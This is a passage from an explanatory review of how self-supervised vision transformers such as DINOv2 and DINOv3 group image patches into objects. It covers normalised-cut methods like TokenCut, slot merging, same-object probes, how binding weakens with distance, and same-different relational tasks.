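where D is a diagonal matrix holding each patch's total link weight. The smallest solution, λ = 0, gives every patch the same number and is no use for splitting. In the example, the next smallest is λ ≈ 0.43, with y = (1, 0.57, −0.57, −1). The positive numbers mark {a, b} and the negative ones {c, d}.

This procedure removes the chaining problem by fixing the number of groups at two in advance. It therefore returns two groups even for a photograph of a blank wall, so its output is not evidence that an image contains two things.

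### TokenCut and its successors

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, applied this method to a small frozen DINO model and called the resulting system TokenCut. They set the link between two patches to 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys in the last attention layer was at least 0.2, and to 0.00001 otherwise. They then split the patches at the average value of y and took the side containing the patch with the largest absolute value of y as the foreground. TokenCut kept the connected foreground region containing that patch and drew a box around it.

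The usual score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the predicted box and a true box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. On VOC07, TokenCut scored 68.8%, LOST scored 61.9%, and boxes drawn from the class token's attention scored 45.8%. LOST is an earlier method that grew a region from a starting patch. All three used the same DINO model, so TokenCut's advantage came from its use of the whole affinity matrix. The threshold made little difference here, with values from 0 to 0.3 giving scores between 67.4% and 68.8%.

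TokenCut finds one object per image, usually the largest prominent one. Wang and colleagues report that it misses objects when several overlap and that it cannot handle occlusion. In the photograph of the two dogs, it might put both dogs in the foreground and the lawn in the background. That result would not show whether DINO separates the dogs.

Later methods kept the normalised cut but changed how many times they applied it. *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (2023) introduced MaskCut, which produces several masks from each image. *Class Agnostic Instance-level Descriptor for Instance Search* (2025) notes that MaskCut makes three cuts and segments far more accurately than TokenCut. It also describes VoteCut, which cuts an image separately with features from six models and combines the results by a vote at each pixel. Its own method keeps splitting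 the image until a stopping condition is met, so the number of regions depends on both the image and the chosen condition. *PANC* (2026) still uses a normalised cut on frozen tokens but adds prior information.

Stronger models did not always improve TokenCut's results. Siméoni and colleagues ran TokenCut on output tokens instead of keys and reported that DINOv2 failed at object discovery, which they partly attributed to artefacts in its tokens. Their largest DINOv3 scored 66.1% on VOC07, higher than its predecessors in that comparison but slightly below the 68.8% that Wang and colleagues got from the keys of a small DINO.

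### Similarity that does not come from the picture

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, found an explanation by giving the models white noise, in which every pixel is independent and neighbouring patches are therefore unrelated. In a few directions, the keys of DINOv2 and DINOv3 still formed smooth or regular patterns across the grid, and these patterns were much the same for different noise images. The original DINO showed the effect only faintly.

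These directions also dominate the similarities between patches in real photographs. In the Base-sized DINOv2, 8% of the directions accounted for 53% of the variance between patches, and in DINOv3, 2% accounted for 65%. Cosine similarity gives every direction the same weight, so the patches group largely by this built-in pattern. Lin and colleagues measured the directions on a noise image and shrank them in the keys of real photographs. TokenCut's score on VOC07 rose from 47.7% to 65.4% for DINOv2 and from 42.5% to 68.1% for DINOv3, close to DINO's 68.7%. Shrinking the same number of random directions did not help.

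They also tested the explanation in reverse by adding DINOv3's noise pattern to DINO's keys. When the pattern took up about the same share of variance as it does in DINOv3, DINO's score fell to DINOv3's level. Adding a version shuffled among the patches lowered the score just as much, so the damage depended on the share of variance in these directions, not on the pattern's spatial arrangement. In training runs that differed only in the loss, the pattern stayed strong through the last layer with a loss on hidden patches but faded with DINO's whole-image loss. A loss on hidden patches also improved DINOv2's segmentation, so a change that helps a trained segmentation layer can make raw similarities harder to interpret.

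The four patches show how rescaling can change groups without removing information. Halving the second coordinate of every vector lowers the similarity of b and c from 0.6 to 0.35, and that of c and d from 0.8 to 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 then gives two groups instead of one. Doubling the coordinate restores the original vectors. Likewise, a linear segmentation layer trained on DINOv3 scored 51.7% with or without the correction, presumably because the layer can learn its own weight for each direction. A bad cut is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to encode objects, and a trained same-object probe may recover what plain similarity misses.

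Other remedies have been less consistent. Rawlekar and colleagues combined query, key and value similarities from selected heads and reported TokenCut gains of 3.6 to 12.4 points. When Lin and colleagues applied that method to six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, results on VOC07 ranged from a 5.0-point loss to a 6.0-point gain.

### Affinity and human judgements

The studies above compare groups of patches with outlines or boxes that annotators drew. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) also measured how easily people group parts of a scene. They showed 72 students photographs with two dots, one at the centre and one about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, and asked whether both dots lay on the same object. Each of 255 photographs had four versions (same or different object, near or far), making 1,020 trials. They matched the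 distances between dots across the same-object and different-object versions so that students could not infer the answer from distance alone.

The students were right 90% of the time, so the main measure was how quickly they answered. They were faster when the dots were on the same object. Moving the second dot further away slowed them in that case but made little difference when the dots were on different objects.

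Adeli and colleagues made two comparisons with nine models. The first used an affinity map from the patch under the central dot. At each threshold, they measured the proportion of patches above it, both inside and outside the object, then summarised the results as the area under a curve. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. DINOv3 had the largest area, closely followed by DINOv2.

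For the second comparison, the researchers trained a small network to predict the students' average reaction time from the vectors of the two dotted patches, then tested it on held-out trials. With DINOv3's vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.348. Reaction times from two halves of the students correlated at only 0.42, which limits how well any model could do. Dividing 0.348 by 0.42 gives DINOv3 a score of 0.83. DINOv2 scored 0.77, MAE 0.74, the original DINO 0.71, and two transformers trained with labels 0.59. Across the nine models, the area from the first comparison and the score from the second had a rank correlation of 0.95.

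Adeli and colleagues also retrained the last block of each labelled transformer to match DINOv3's table of patch similarities. This raised the score from 0.59 to 0.72 for one model and 0.70 for the other, while matching DINOv3's class token instead brought no improvement. The correlation therefore seems to reflect an effect of the patch similarities themselves, and not only DINOv3's general quality.

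The link between affinity and human grouping is still indirect. The trained network received both full vectors, not their similarity, so the reaction-time scores do not show that cosine similarity alone predicts human behaviour. The correlation of 0.95 is based on only nine models, several of them closely related. The photographs also had a well-defined object at the centre, and the researchers removed cases where it was unclear which object a dot was on, so the results provide little evidence about scenes where people disagree about what counts as one object.

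This study ranks DINOv2 and DINOv3 above DINO, while TokenCut on uncorrected keys ranks them below it. Much of this disagreement is probably due to the different tasks. The affinity map uses output tokens and starts from a patch known to lie on an object, so it only has to rank the other patches. TokenCut has to divide the whole image correctly without a starting patch, and Lin and colleagues ran it mainly on keys.

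### Overlap between slots

Slots allow a different measurement because each has an attention map giving its share of every patch. If p_n and q_n are two slots' shares of patch n, *When Slots Compete*, from March 2026, defines their overlap as

overlap(p, q) = Σ_n p_n q_n / Σ_n (p_n + q_n − p_n q_n)

The measure is symmetric. Suppose four patches cover the left dog and two slots each take half of every patch. The numerator is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the denominator is 4 × 0.75 = 3, which gives an overlap of 0.33. This is the highest possible value, because the slots' shares of a patch cannot add up to more than one. A score of 0.33 can look like mild overlap, but it means the two slots compete completely for the same patches.

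Now suppose one slot takes 0.9 of each of the two head patches and 0.1 of each of the two body patches, and the other slot does the reverse. The overlap is only 0.10, although the two slots still divide one dog. The measure detects slots that compete for the same patches, but it can miss an object that slots have divided neatly into parts.

Slot merging replaces the two slots that overlap most with a single slot. The new slot's vector is the average of the two slots' vectors, weighted by each slot's total share of the patches, and its attention map is the sum of their maps. If the slots account for 30 and 10 patches' worth of attention, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The procedure then recalculates the overlaps and repeats until none exceeds a threshold.

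Merging slots during training raised DINOSAUR's average best overlap with individual objects from 44.0% to 47.8% on PASCAL VOC, and from 42.4% to 48.4% on MOVi-C, a set of synthetic scenes. Merging only after training gave 46.0% on VOC and 44.5% on MOVi-C. That version suits post-hoc interpretation better because it leaves the trained weights unchanged, but its gain on VOC is uncertain because the original score there varied by 1.9 points between runs. Merging during training also raised the VOC score for whole classes from 51.2% to 55.3%. Switching off surplus slots without combining them left that score unchanged, so combining the slots mattered.

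The threshold is again partly the interpreter's choice. *When Slots Compete* estimates it from the distribution of overlaps in each dataset, but uses the average estimate for two datasets and one standard deviation below the average for two others. The choice of score also matters. On the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, merging raised the adjusted Rand index for foreground objects from 32.2% to 64.1%, but the paper leaves this score out of its main comparisons because it favours methods that merge too much.

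Overlapping objects remain difficult because the attention maps depend on DINO's tokens, which do not always separate neighbouring objects. If DINO gives the two dogs nearly the same vectors, two slots may each attend to both dogs, and merging those slots will represent the dogs as a single entity.

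## Testing whether two patches belong to the same object

A trained probe may separate the two dogs where cosine similarity does not. The interpreter takes pairs of patches from photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, trains the probe to classify each pair as "same object" or "different objects", and tests it on new photographs. A good score would be evidence of object binding, meaning that the model encodes which parts of an image belong together.

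Li and colleagues ran this test on several large vision transformers in October 2025. Singal (2026) repeated it in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* while tracking distance, size and class, and found that a single accuracy figure leaves out a lot.

### Four ways to compare two tokens

Let x and y be two tokens of length d from the same layer. The simplest probe gives each token a number and adds the two numbers:

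φ_lin(x, y) = Wx + Wy

where W is a row of d learned weights. A sum cannot express agreement. Suppose one direction holds +1 for patches of the left dog and −1 for patches of the right dog. Two patches on the left dog add up to 2, two on the right dog to −2, and one from each to 0. No single cut-off puts 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. Multiplying the values gives 1, 1 and −1, which are easy to separate.

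The quadratic probe therefore multiplies:

φ_quad(x, y) = xᵀWᵀWy = (Wx)·(Wy)

Here W has k rows, with k much smaller than d. The probe projects each token onto k learned directions and takes the dot product of the results. Like cosine similarity, this measures how similar the tokens are, but only along the learned directions.

A diagonal version multiplies only matching coordinates, with one weight for each:

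φ_diag(x, y) = Σ_i w_i x_i y_i

If the model kept its grouping information in a few dedicated coordinates, this version should do as well as the full one.

The class probe never compares the tokens directly. It turns each into a probability distribution over object classes, p = softmax(W_c x) and q = softmax(W_c y), and scores the pair by

p·q = Σ_c p(c) q(c)

Two patches that the probe confidently labels "dog" score close to 1, even if they show different dogs. Li and colleagues trained one version of the probe on the class of each patch, another on the identity of each object, and a third directly on pairs of patches.

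On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. The diagonal probe beat the linear one although both have the same number of weights, so the advantage of multiplying does not come from a bigger classifier. The full quadratic probe beat the diagonal one, which suggests that the information is spread over many coordinates. Training the class probe on pairs worked better than training it on single patches, presumably because forcing each patch into a class discards detail.

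The quadratic probe's lead over the class probes is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that the model distinguishes individual objects, such as two cars of the same make, but part of the lead could come from position. If tokens contain their position in the image, a quadratic probe can learn a product of two tokens that is large whenever the patches are close together, which a probe that uses only classes can't do.

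### How much better than guessing

Li and colleagues resized each photograph from ADE20K so that DINOv2 divided it into 1,369 patches, drew 64 of them at random, and trained the probe on the pairs among those. Always answering "different" is wrong for 27.4% of these pairs. The last column of the table gives the share of those errors that each probe removes. For DINOv2-Large, that share is (90.2 − 72.6) / 27.4, or 64%.

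| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always "different" | 72.6% | 0% |
| Distance between the patches | 77.2% | 17% |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

MAE's probe reaches 76.3% accuracy, but it removes only 14% of the errors and does slightly worse than a rule that uses distance alone. DINOv2-Large's probe removes about 57% of the errors that the distance rule leaves, so it must use something besides distance, at least for some pairs.

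The figures for CLIP and MAE come from the corrected version of the study, dated January 2026. In the October 2025 version, Li and colleagues reported 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE, and 76.3% for a transformer trained with ImageNet labels, and concluded that self-supervised training produces binding and that training with labels largely does not. In the corrected version, they report weak binding in MAE and clear binding in the model trained with labels.

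After the correction, learning without labels no longer separates the good scores from the bad ones. Models with much the same architecture still score differently, so the architecture alone does not produce a strong signal. The first version explained MAE's good score by saying that a model has to work out which object a hidden patch between two objects belongs to before it can fill the patch in. That explanation sounds just as sensible now that MAE no longer has a good score, so its plausibility was never much evidence.

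### The red cars

To test the probe on objects that look alike, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another brand, and a red boat. They applied the trained quadratic probes layer by layer to DINOv2-Large. In early layers, the scores linked patches on red surfaces, including the boat's hull. In middle layers, they mostly linked patches within the same vehicle. In later layers, they linked patches across all the red cars.

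A simpler picture of two identical cars and a boat showed the same result in more detail. Before layer 12, pairs with one patch on each car correctly scored close to 0. By the final layer, many scored close to 1.

To tell the copies apart, the network has to start from their positions, because matching patches of the two cars have identical pixels. If two such patches also had identical position embeddings, they would have the same query, key and value. They would then give the same weights to every other token and receive the same output from attention. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so it could not make them differ either. Li and colleagues trained another probe to read each patch's coordinates and found that its error rose markedly at layer 21 of 24. They suggest that DINO's training rewards outputs that ignore position, and that the network drops the position information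 after using it.

Li and colleagues also placed four identical cars in one picture, each aligned in the same way with the patch grid, and subtracted the vectors of car A's patches from those of the matching patches on B, C and D. The differences formed three separate clusters in just three dimensions, one each for B, C and D. They interpret this as a low-dimensional code for object identity. A code for position could also produce this result, because every patch on car B is displaced from its counterpart on car A by the same amount, and the same holds for C and D. Their derivation includes any effect of position in the "binding" part of the vector, so the experiment was not designed to separate position from identity.

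If the model uses this information, attention should favour patches with high same-object scores. Li and colleagues used the two-car picture to correlate the scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. The correlations were 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle layers and close to zero in early layers. Squaring the two middle-layer values gives the share of variation in attention that the scores account for, about 3% to 4%. A permutation test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but correlations of this size could arise if the scores and attention both depend on distance or colour.

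### Shuffling and injecting the same-object component

A stronger test is to change the component and check for an effect. Li and colleagues assume that each token is h = f + b, where f describes the patch and b encodes which other patches belong to the same object. They take the projection found by the quadratic probe as b. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled b among half or all of the patches in each image, then retrained the segmentation layers that use the result.

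They also did the reverse, using the true object masks to move each patch's b towards the average for its object:

b̃_i = (1 − α) b̄_object + α b_i

With α = 1 nothing changes, and with α = 0 every patch of an object receives the same b.

| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Injected, α = 0.5 | Injected, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for classes | 44.14% | 41.03% | 39.20% | 44.91% | 43.59% |
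| Accuracy for individual objects | 35.14% | 31.39% | 28.19% | 36.37% | 37.02% |
| DINO loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 | – | – |

Shuffling everything lowered the score by 4.9 points for classes and 7.0 for individual objects, and raised the loss by 9%. If b held object identity, we would expect the larger drop for individual objects. Injection raised the score for individual objects by 1.9 points, but some gain is unsurprising because injection uses the correct masks, which puts part of the answer into the vectors. Full injection slightly lowered the score for classes, which is more informative because it shows that b also contained something useful that varies within an object.

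Li and colleagues describe no control that shuffles an unrelated subspace of equal size, so there is no baseline for the 7.0-point drop in segmentation accuracy. Moving any k-dimensional part of each token to the wrong patch might lower accuracy, particularly if that part encodes position. They also measured the loss without DINOv2's patch-level term and with the same pretrained network as both student and teacher.

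They describe the clean split into f and b as a simplification and the rise in the loss as indirect evidence, so they do not make a causal claim.

### Binding weakens with distance

Singal starts from the fact that two random patches of one object are usually close together. A probe could score well by linking neighbours while failing on the nose and tail of a large dog. He therefore looked only at pairs from the same object and measured how often the probe links them at each distance d, counted in patches. The results fit the curve

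P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

The term c is the level that the curve approaches for very distant pairs, and a is the curve's height above c at distance zero. This extra height shrinks to 37% of its previous value with every λ patches of distance. On photographs from COCO, DINOv3 gave λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43, so the extra height halves about every 3.8 patches.

Object size could have produced this curve without any effect of distance, since only large objects contain distant pairs and large objects might be harder for other reasons. Singal therefore grouped objects by the number of patches they cover and measured the decline within each group. For DINOv3 at layer 6, on ADE20K, the probabilities were:

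| Distance d | Objects of 8–16 patches | 16–32 patches | 32–64 patches | 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the table, the probability changes far more with the distance between patches (down a column) than with object size (along a row). Distance explains most of the drop in accuracy on large objects, although accuracy is still slightly lower for the largest objects when the patches are far apart. Without separating distance from size, Singal found that accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more.

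The decline could also have come from the probe. Singal used three kinds: the bilinear form xᵀWy + b, a weighted sum of the products x_i y_i (which he calls linear, though it has the form of Li and colleagues' diagonal probe), and a small neural network that takes the products and the absolute differences as input. The probability declined with every probe in both DINOv2 and DINOv3, but by different amounts. In DINOv3, it was lower for pairs more than 15 patches apart than for pairs less than 4 apart by 0.19 with the bilinear probe, 0.33 with the weighted sum and 0.44 with the network. He therefore attributes the decline itself to the model but treats the exact value of λ as uncertain.

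On COCO, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ ≈ 7.6 and c ≈ 0.42. MAE gave no usable curve because its probe was barely better than chance at telling same-object from different-object pairs (AUC 0.54).

Singal concedes that a decline with distance is largely to be expected, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar vectors. He bases his argument on the floor and its connection with object class.

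### Two dogs, a mug and its handle

The probe often mistakes two objects of the same class for one object. For pairs of patches on different objects, Singal found that the probe's accuracy was 13.5 percentage points lower in DINOv2, and 12.5 points lower in DINOv3, when the objects shared a class.

Pairs from the same class might simply lie closer together, as two chairs at a table do. Singal dealt with this by stratified matching. He sorted the pairs into bins by distance, compared same-class and different-class pairs within each bin, and took a weighted average of the differences:

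gap = Σ_b w_b (r_different class, b − r_same class, b)

where r is the rate of correct answers in bin b and w_b is that bin's weight.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a probe wrongly links 30% of near pairs and 10% of far pairs, regardless of class. If 80% of same-class pairs are near but only 20% of different-class pairs are, the error rates are 26% and 14%. This 12-point gap is about as large as the real one, yet it comes entirely from distance. Matching pairs by distance would remove it, because same-class and different-class pairs have the same error rate within each distance bin.

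The real gap was still 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size. A classifier that applied a threshold to cosine similarity had a gap of only 4.8 points for DINOv2 and 6.0 for DINOv3. The trained probe is therefore more likely than plain similarity to treat two dogs as one object. This supports Singal's view that the probe has learned something about class, and counts against the idea that training isolates object identity.

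In DINOv2-Large, the gap was 6.7 points about a quarter of the way through the network, 13.5 at the middle, 6.8 at three quarters and 4.0 at the end. This disagrees with the red-car test, in which the merging of same-class objects increased in later layers. The two results may not be comparable, since one is an average over ADE20K and the other comes from one picture containing exact copies. But the claim that later layers shift from individual objects to classes rests on very few pictures, and Singal's average shows the opposite trend. He probed only four layers and calls his findings on depth preliminary.

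ADE20K marks some parts separately from the objects they belong to, such as the handle of a mug. Singal formed pairs with one patch on the part and the other on the whole. The probe linked these pairs as often as it linked two patches within the whole, and much more often than patches on unrelated objects. He concludes that the representation groups parts with wholes. The training labels could also explain the result, because the probe was trained to link everything inside an object's outline, and a mug's outline normally includes its handle. A second probe trained on part outlines might use the same vectors to distinguish the handle from the rest of the mug. The result does show that "same object" in these studies means the whole object as ADE20K's annotators outlined it.

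At first, partly hidden objects seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones. When objects were matched for size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Singal explains that partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. But larger objects bind worse in his other results, so the size difference should have made partly hidden objects bind worse. The matched figures may still be right, but the reason for the original difference remains unclear.

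Occlusion did reduce a probe's performance in a different test. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, rendered scenes of coloured solids and lowered the camera so that objects hid more of each other. They measured what share of the uncertainty about which colour belongs to which shape a probe could resolve from DINOv2-Large, beyond what follows from knowing the colours and shapes present. The share fell steadily from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest. Their probe received the class token and an average of all the patch tokens, while Singal's received two visible patches. A model could easily still represent the visible patches of a half-hidden dog as one object while its summary of the whole scene became less reliable.

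### What the floor can show

Singal argues that proximity cannot explain how often distant patches of the same object remain linked, because the curve levels off at c. The curve leaves out the pairs of patches needed to tell whether this conclusion follows.

His training data contained equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would output 0.5. A floor of 0.43 means that, for distant patches on one dog, the probe rates "different" as more likely than "same". The scores could still help identify which distant patches belong together if equally distant patches on two different dogs scored 0.15, but not if those also scored 0.43.

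A probe could produce the whole curve without using the image. Suppose its only input is the distance between the two patches, and its output is the share of training pairs at that distance that came from the same object. That share is high for near pairs and lower for far ones, so the probe's output for same-object pairs would start high, fall, and might well level off. At each distance, its output for different-object pairs would be exactly the same.

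Singal does not report the rate for different-object pairs by distance, so the paper does not show that the floor is evidence of binding. The same-class gap is partial support, because it remains after matching on distance, and a probe that used only distance would show no gap. But the gap shows that the probe responds to class. If class produces the floor, the floor would be just as high for pairs with one patch on the left dog and one on the right dog.

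The link between the floor and class is uncertain. On COCO, the same-class gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects under 24 patches, and it faded on large ones. Singal explains that there is little binding at long range for class to distort, but a class signal that doesn't weaken with distance should still be visible on large objects. The floor, c, is also hard to estimate when λ is large. At DINOv2's last layer, the fit gave λ = 15.7 and a floor near zero. With that λ, a quarter of the distance-dependent term would remain at 22 patches, so the estimated floor is mostly an extrapolation.

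### Matching every pair

*Objects as Addresses* (November 2026) provides much of the missing comparison. In its main test, both patches in every pair lie on objects of the same category in the same image. For each offset, such as three patches across and one down, the test includes as many pairs from the same object as from two different ones. Distance, direction and category therefore cannot be used to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Proximity alone reached an area under the curve of 0.79 on COCO before this matching and fell to chance afterwards.

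Cosine similarity between tokens did little better than chance on the matched pairs, scoring 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. The best measures taken inside attention heads scored 0.62 to 0.81 on held-out photographs. These included the similarity of two patches' queries or keys, their query-key score, and the attention between them. The study used labels to choose the best layer and head for each model, but it chose them on separate images and trained no probe.

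This supports Li and colleagues' main claim. The query-key score of patches i and j is q_i·k_j = h_iᵀW_QᵀW_K h_j, where h_i and h_j are the tokens entering the layer. It has the same form as a quadratic probe, but the model learned the matrices during its own training. In DINOv2-Base this score reached 0.74 on the matched pairs. Since the score depends only on the two tokens and fixed offsets, the tokens must contain information about individual objects beyond relative position and category. We don't yet know how well a trained probe would do on the same pairs, because neither Li and colleagues nor Singal matched pairs on both relative position and category.

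*Objects as Addresses* also found a way in which position can serve binding without amounting to a shortcut. For each patch, it computes the average place that the patch reads from:

μ_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j

where p_j is the grid position of patch j and A_ij is the attention that i pays to j, rescaled to sum to one over the image patches. Patches on one object tend to share this "address" even if they look different. In DINOv2, closeness of addresses separated matched pairs with a score of 0.87. When the study replaced the attention map with one from another photograph, the score was 0.52, and a map that depended only on distance also gave 0.52. The addresses therefore reflect the objects in the picture at hand.

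The red-car result looks less general given a test on a scene with two pixel-identical zebras. Attention heads at layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2-Base and DINOv3-Base gave each zebra its own address. When one zebra moved, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.7 patches and the other's by 1.0. So a probe on whole tokens may merge identical objects at a depth where some attention heads still distinguish them.

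The same study included an intervention with the kind of control that the shuffling experiment lacked. In 215 scenes, the part of the query that steers attention towards a region was copied from a patch on person B to a patch on person A, replacing the original. The balance of attention, measured from −1 (only A) to +1 (only B), moved from −0.50 to +0.22. Random changes of equal size that did not affect this part gave −0.49. Attention in later heads also shifted towards B but remained stronger on A, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the patch belonged to in the rest of the network.

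### The puzzle of MAE

MAE was among the strongest models in *Objects as Addresses*, scoring 0.81 on held-out photographs, although the probes of Li and colleagues and of Singal found almost nothing in it. It also did well in *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026), which trained the quadratic probe on pictures of two identical blobs only 5 to 12 pixels apart. The blobs had the same colour, shape and texture, so the probe could not rely on appearance, and the narrow gap made nearness a poor guide. MAE reached 99.0% accuracy and DINOv2 98.7%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.1%.

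To find out what the probe relied on, Tartaglini and Lepori rotated the patches or shuffled them within each blob, which broke up the outline. The best accuracy on these pictures was 87.3% for MAE and 87.2% for DINOv2. A continuous outline helps, but the probe keeps most of its accuracy without one. Some of the drop may also come from training the probe on whole shapes and testing it on broken ones. Certain attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded strongly when an edge continued from one patch into the next. Disabling the top five often lowered the probe's accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones, though the researchers call these results somewhat preliminary.

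The results for MAE may conflict for several reasons. Singal tested one layer of a Large model with one probe, while both studies with good results used Base models and searched across layers. Blobs on a plain background are also far simpler than furnished rooms. Whatever the reason, MAE's poor probe scores show that information about objects is hard to read from its tokens with that method, not that the information is missing.

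### What "the model binds objects" may mean

In its weakest sense, the phrase means that a probe can often tell from two frozen tokens whether they lie on the same object, and can do so more accurately than it could from distance alone. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures and the matched pairs in *Objects as Addresses* together provide strong evidence of this for DINOv2.

Singal's results suggest that the token vectors, as measured by his probes, don't contain anything like a label for each dog, shared by all of that dog's patches and by no others. Links weaken between distant patches, and two dogs are harder to tell apart than a dog and a chair. An object's patches may instead be connected through chains of local links, such as ear to neck and neck to back. The thresholded similarity graph also joined patches by chaining links, and both carry the risk that the chain will continue into a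 second dog where the two touch. The shared addresses look more like a common label, but they belong to particular heads.

Features, as well as patches, can belong to the same object, as when a model has to represent that the brown dog is the one lying down. Huang and colleagues treat this as a separate question from the grouping of patches. In their test with 18 coloured shapes per picture, probes recovered 92.2% of the information about which colour-shape combinations were present from DINOv2-Large's patch tokens, but only 48.5% from its class token. A system that reads only the class token could therefore mix up which colour goes with which shape, even when the patch tokens contain that information. Huang and colleagues add that their probes measure what can be decoded, not what the model uses.

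For the photograph of the two dogs, the most useful report would give separate probe scores for patch pairs within the left dog, within the right dog and across the two, at equal distances. If within-dog pairs score higher than across-dog pairs at every distance where the two can be compared, "same dog" fairly describes what the probe detects. If they score higher only when the patches are neighbours, "same nearby surface" is a better description. If across-dog pairs score as high as within-dog pairs, the probe is detecting the category "dog" rather than whether the patches belong to the same animal.

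## Testing sameness and spatial relations between objects

The same-object probes that Li and colleagues trained compare patches, so they can show which patches make up each of two dogs in an image. They don't show how a model relates one dog to the other, such as whether the two look alike or which one stands on the left. Sameness between objects also means matching in shape and colour, so two identical red cars count as the same, even though a same-object probe should classify them as different objects.

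### Two tasks about sameness

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues trained vision transformers on two such tasks. In the discrimination task, each image shows two small objects on a white background, and the model must answer "same" if they match in both shape and colour and "different" otherwise. The 16 shapes and 16 colours give 256 possible objects. Every pixel's colour varied randomly, so two red objects never matched exactly and the models could not succeed by comparing single pixels.

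Each object filled exactly one or four patches, depending on the model's patch size, so the researchers knew which tokens belonged to which object without having to find the entities first.

The relational match-to-sample task uses two pairs of objects. If a and b are the objects in one pair and c and d those in the other, the correct answer is "same" when

(a = b) = (c = d)

Two red stars and two blue circles count as "same" because the objects within each pair match. A red star with a green cross and a blue circle with a pink square also count as "same", because the objects within each pair differ. The objects in one pair don't need to resemble those in the other, so the model has to compare the relations within the pairs. Children under six struggle with tasks of this kind.

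Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 6,400 images per task, half of them "same". They then tested the discrimination models, without further training, on 1,024 realistic renderings of three-dimensional objects on a table. Guessing would score about 50% in every column.

| Pretraining | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
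| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| None | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

### From attention within objects to attention between them

To see how the models reached their answers, the researchers scored every attention head from 0 (local) to 1 (global). For each object in an image, they added up the attention from its patches to other patches, leaving out the class token, and calculated the share that went outside the object. The higher of the two objects' shares was the head's score for that image. For example, if the shares were 30% and 60%, the score was 0.6. Each head's final score was its average over 1,000 images.

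In CLIP, local heads dominated the first half of the network, and global heads became dominant around layer 6. Attention within objects peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in match-to-sample. In match-to-sample, attention between the pairs peaked later still. A person might solve the task in this order. After layer 6, almost all the attention from object patches went to the blank background, possibly because the model uses background tokens for storage.

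DINOv2 showed similar stages, though less cleanly, and the model pretrained with ImageNet labels followed them loosely. DINO and MAE mixed local and global heads throughout, and the discrimination model trained from random weights had almost no local heads.

The stages were neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. MAE reached 93.4% on match-to-sample without them, while DINOv2 showed them on the realistic scenes and still scored 48.0%. The evidence is stronger that they help a model trained from random weights. One such model rose from chance to over 90% on match-to-sample when extra loss terms encouraged both the sequence of attention and separate encoding of shape and colour, but neither kind of term was enough alone.

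### Swapping a colour between two images

Attention weights show which tokens exchange information but not what that information is. To find out, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of a vector that holds one property. The method searches over directions because networks often spread a property across many neurons (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026).

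Suppose the first image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the model answers "different". A second image contains a brown object, and its correct answer is also "different". The researchers run the model on both images up to a chosen layer. They then take the orange cross's token from the first image (h_base) and the brown object's token from the second (h_source), and compute

h′ = Rᵀ[m ⊙ Rh_source + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh_base]

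R is a learned rotation, and Rᵀ reverses it. The list m contains a one for each coordinate to copy and a zero for each to leave unchanged, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The researchers replace h_base with h′ and run the rest of the model. If the copied coordinates hold colour and nothing else that matters, the model should now process the image as if it showed two brown crosses and output "same".

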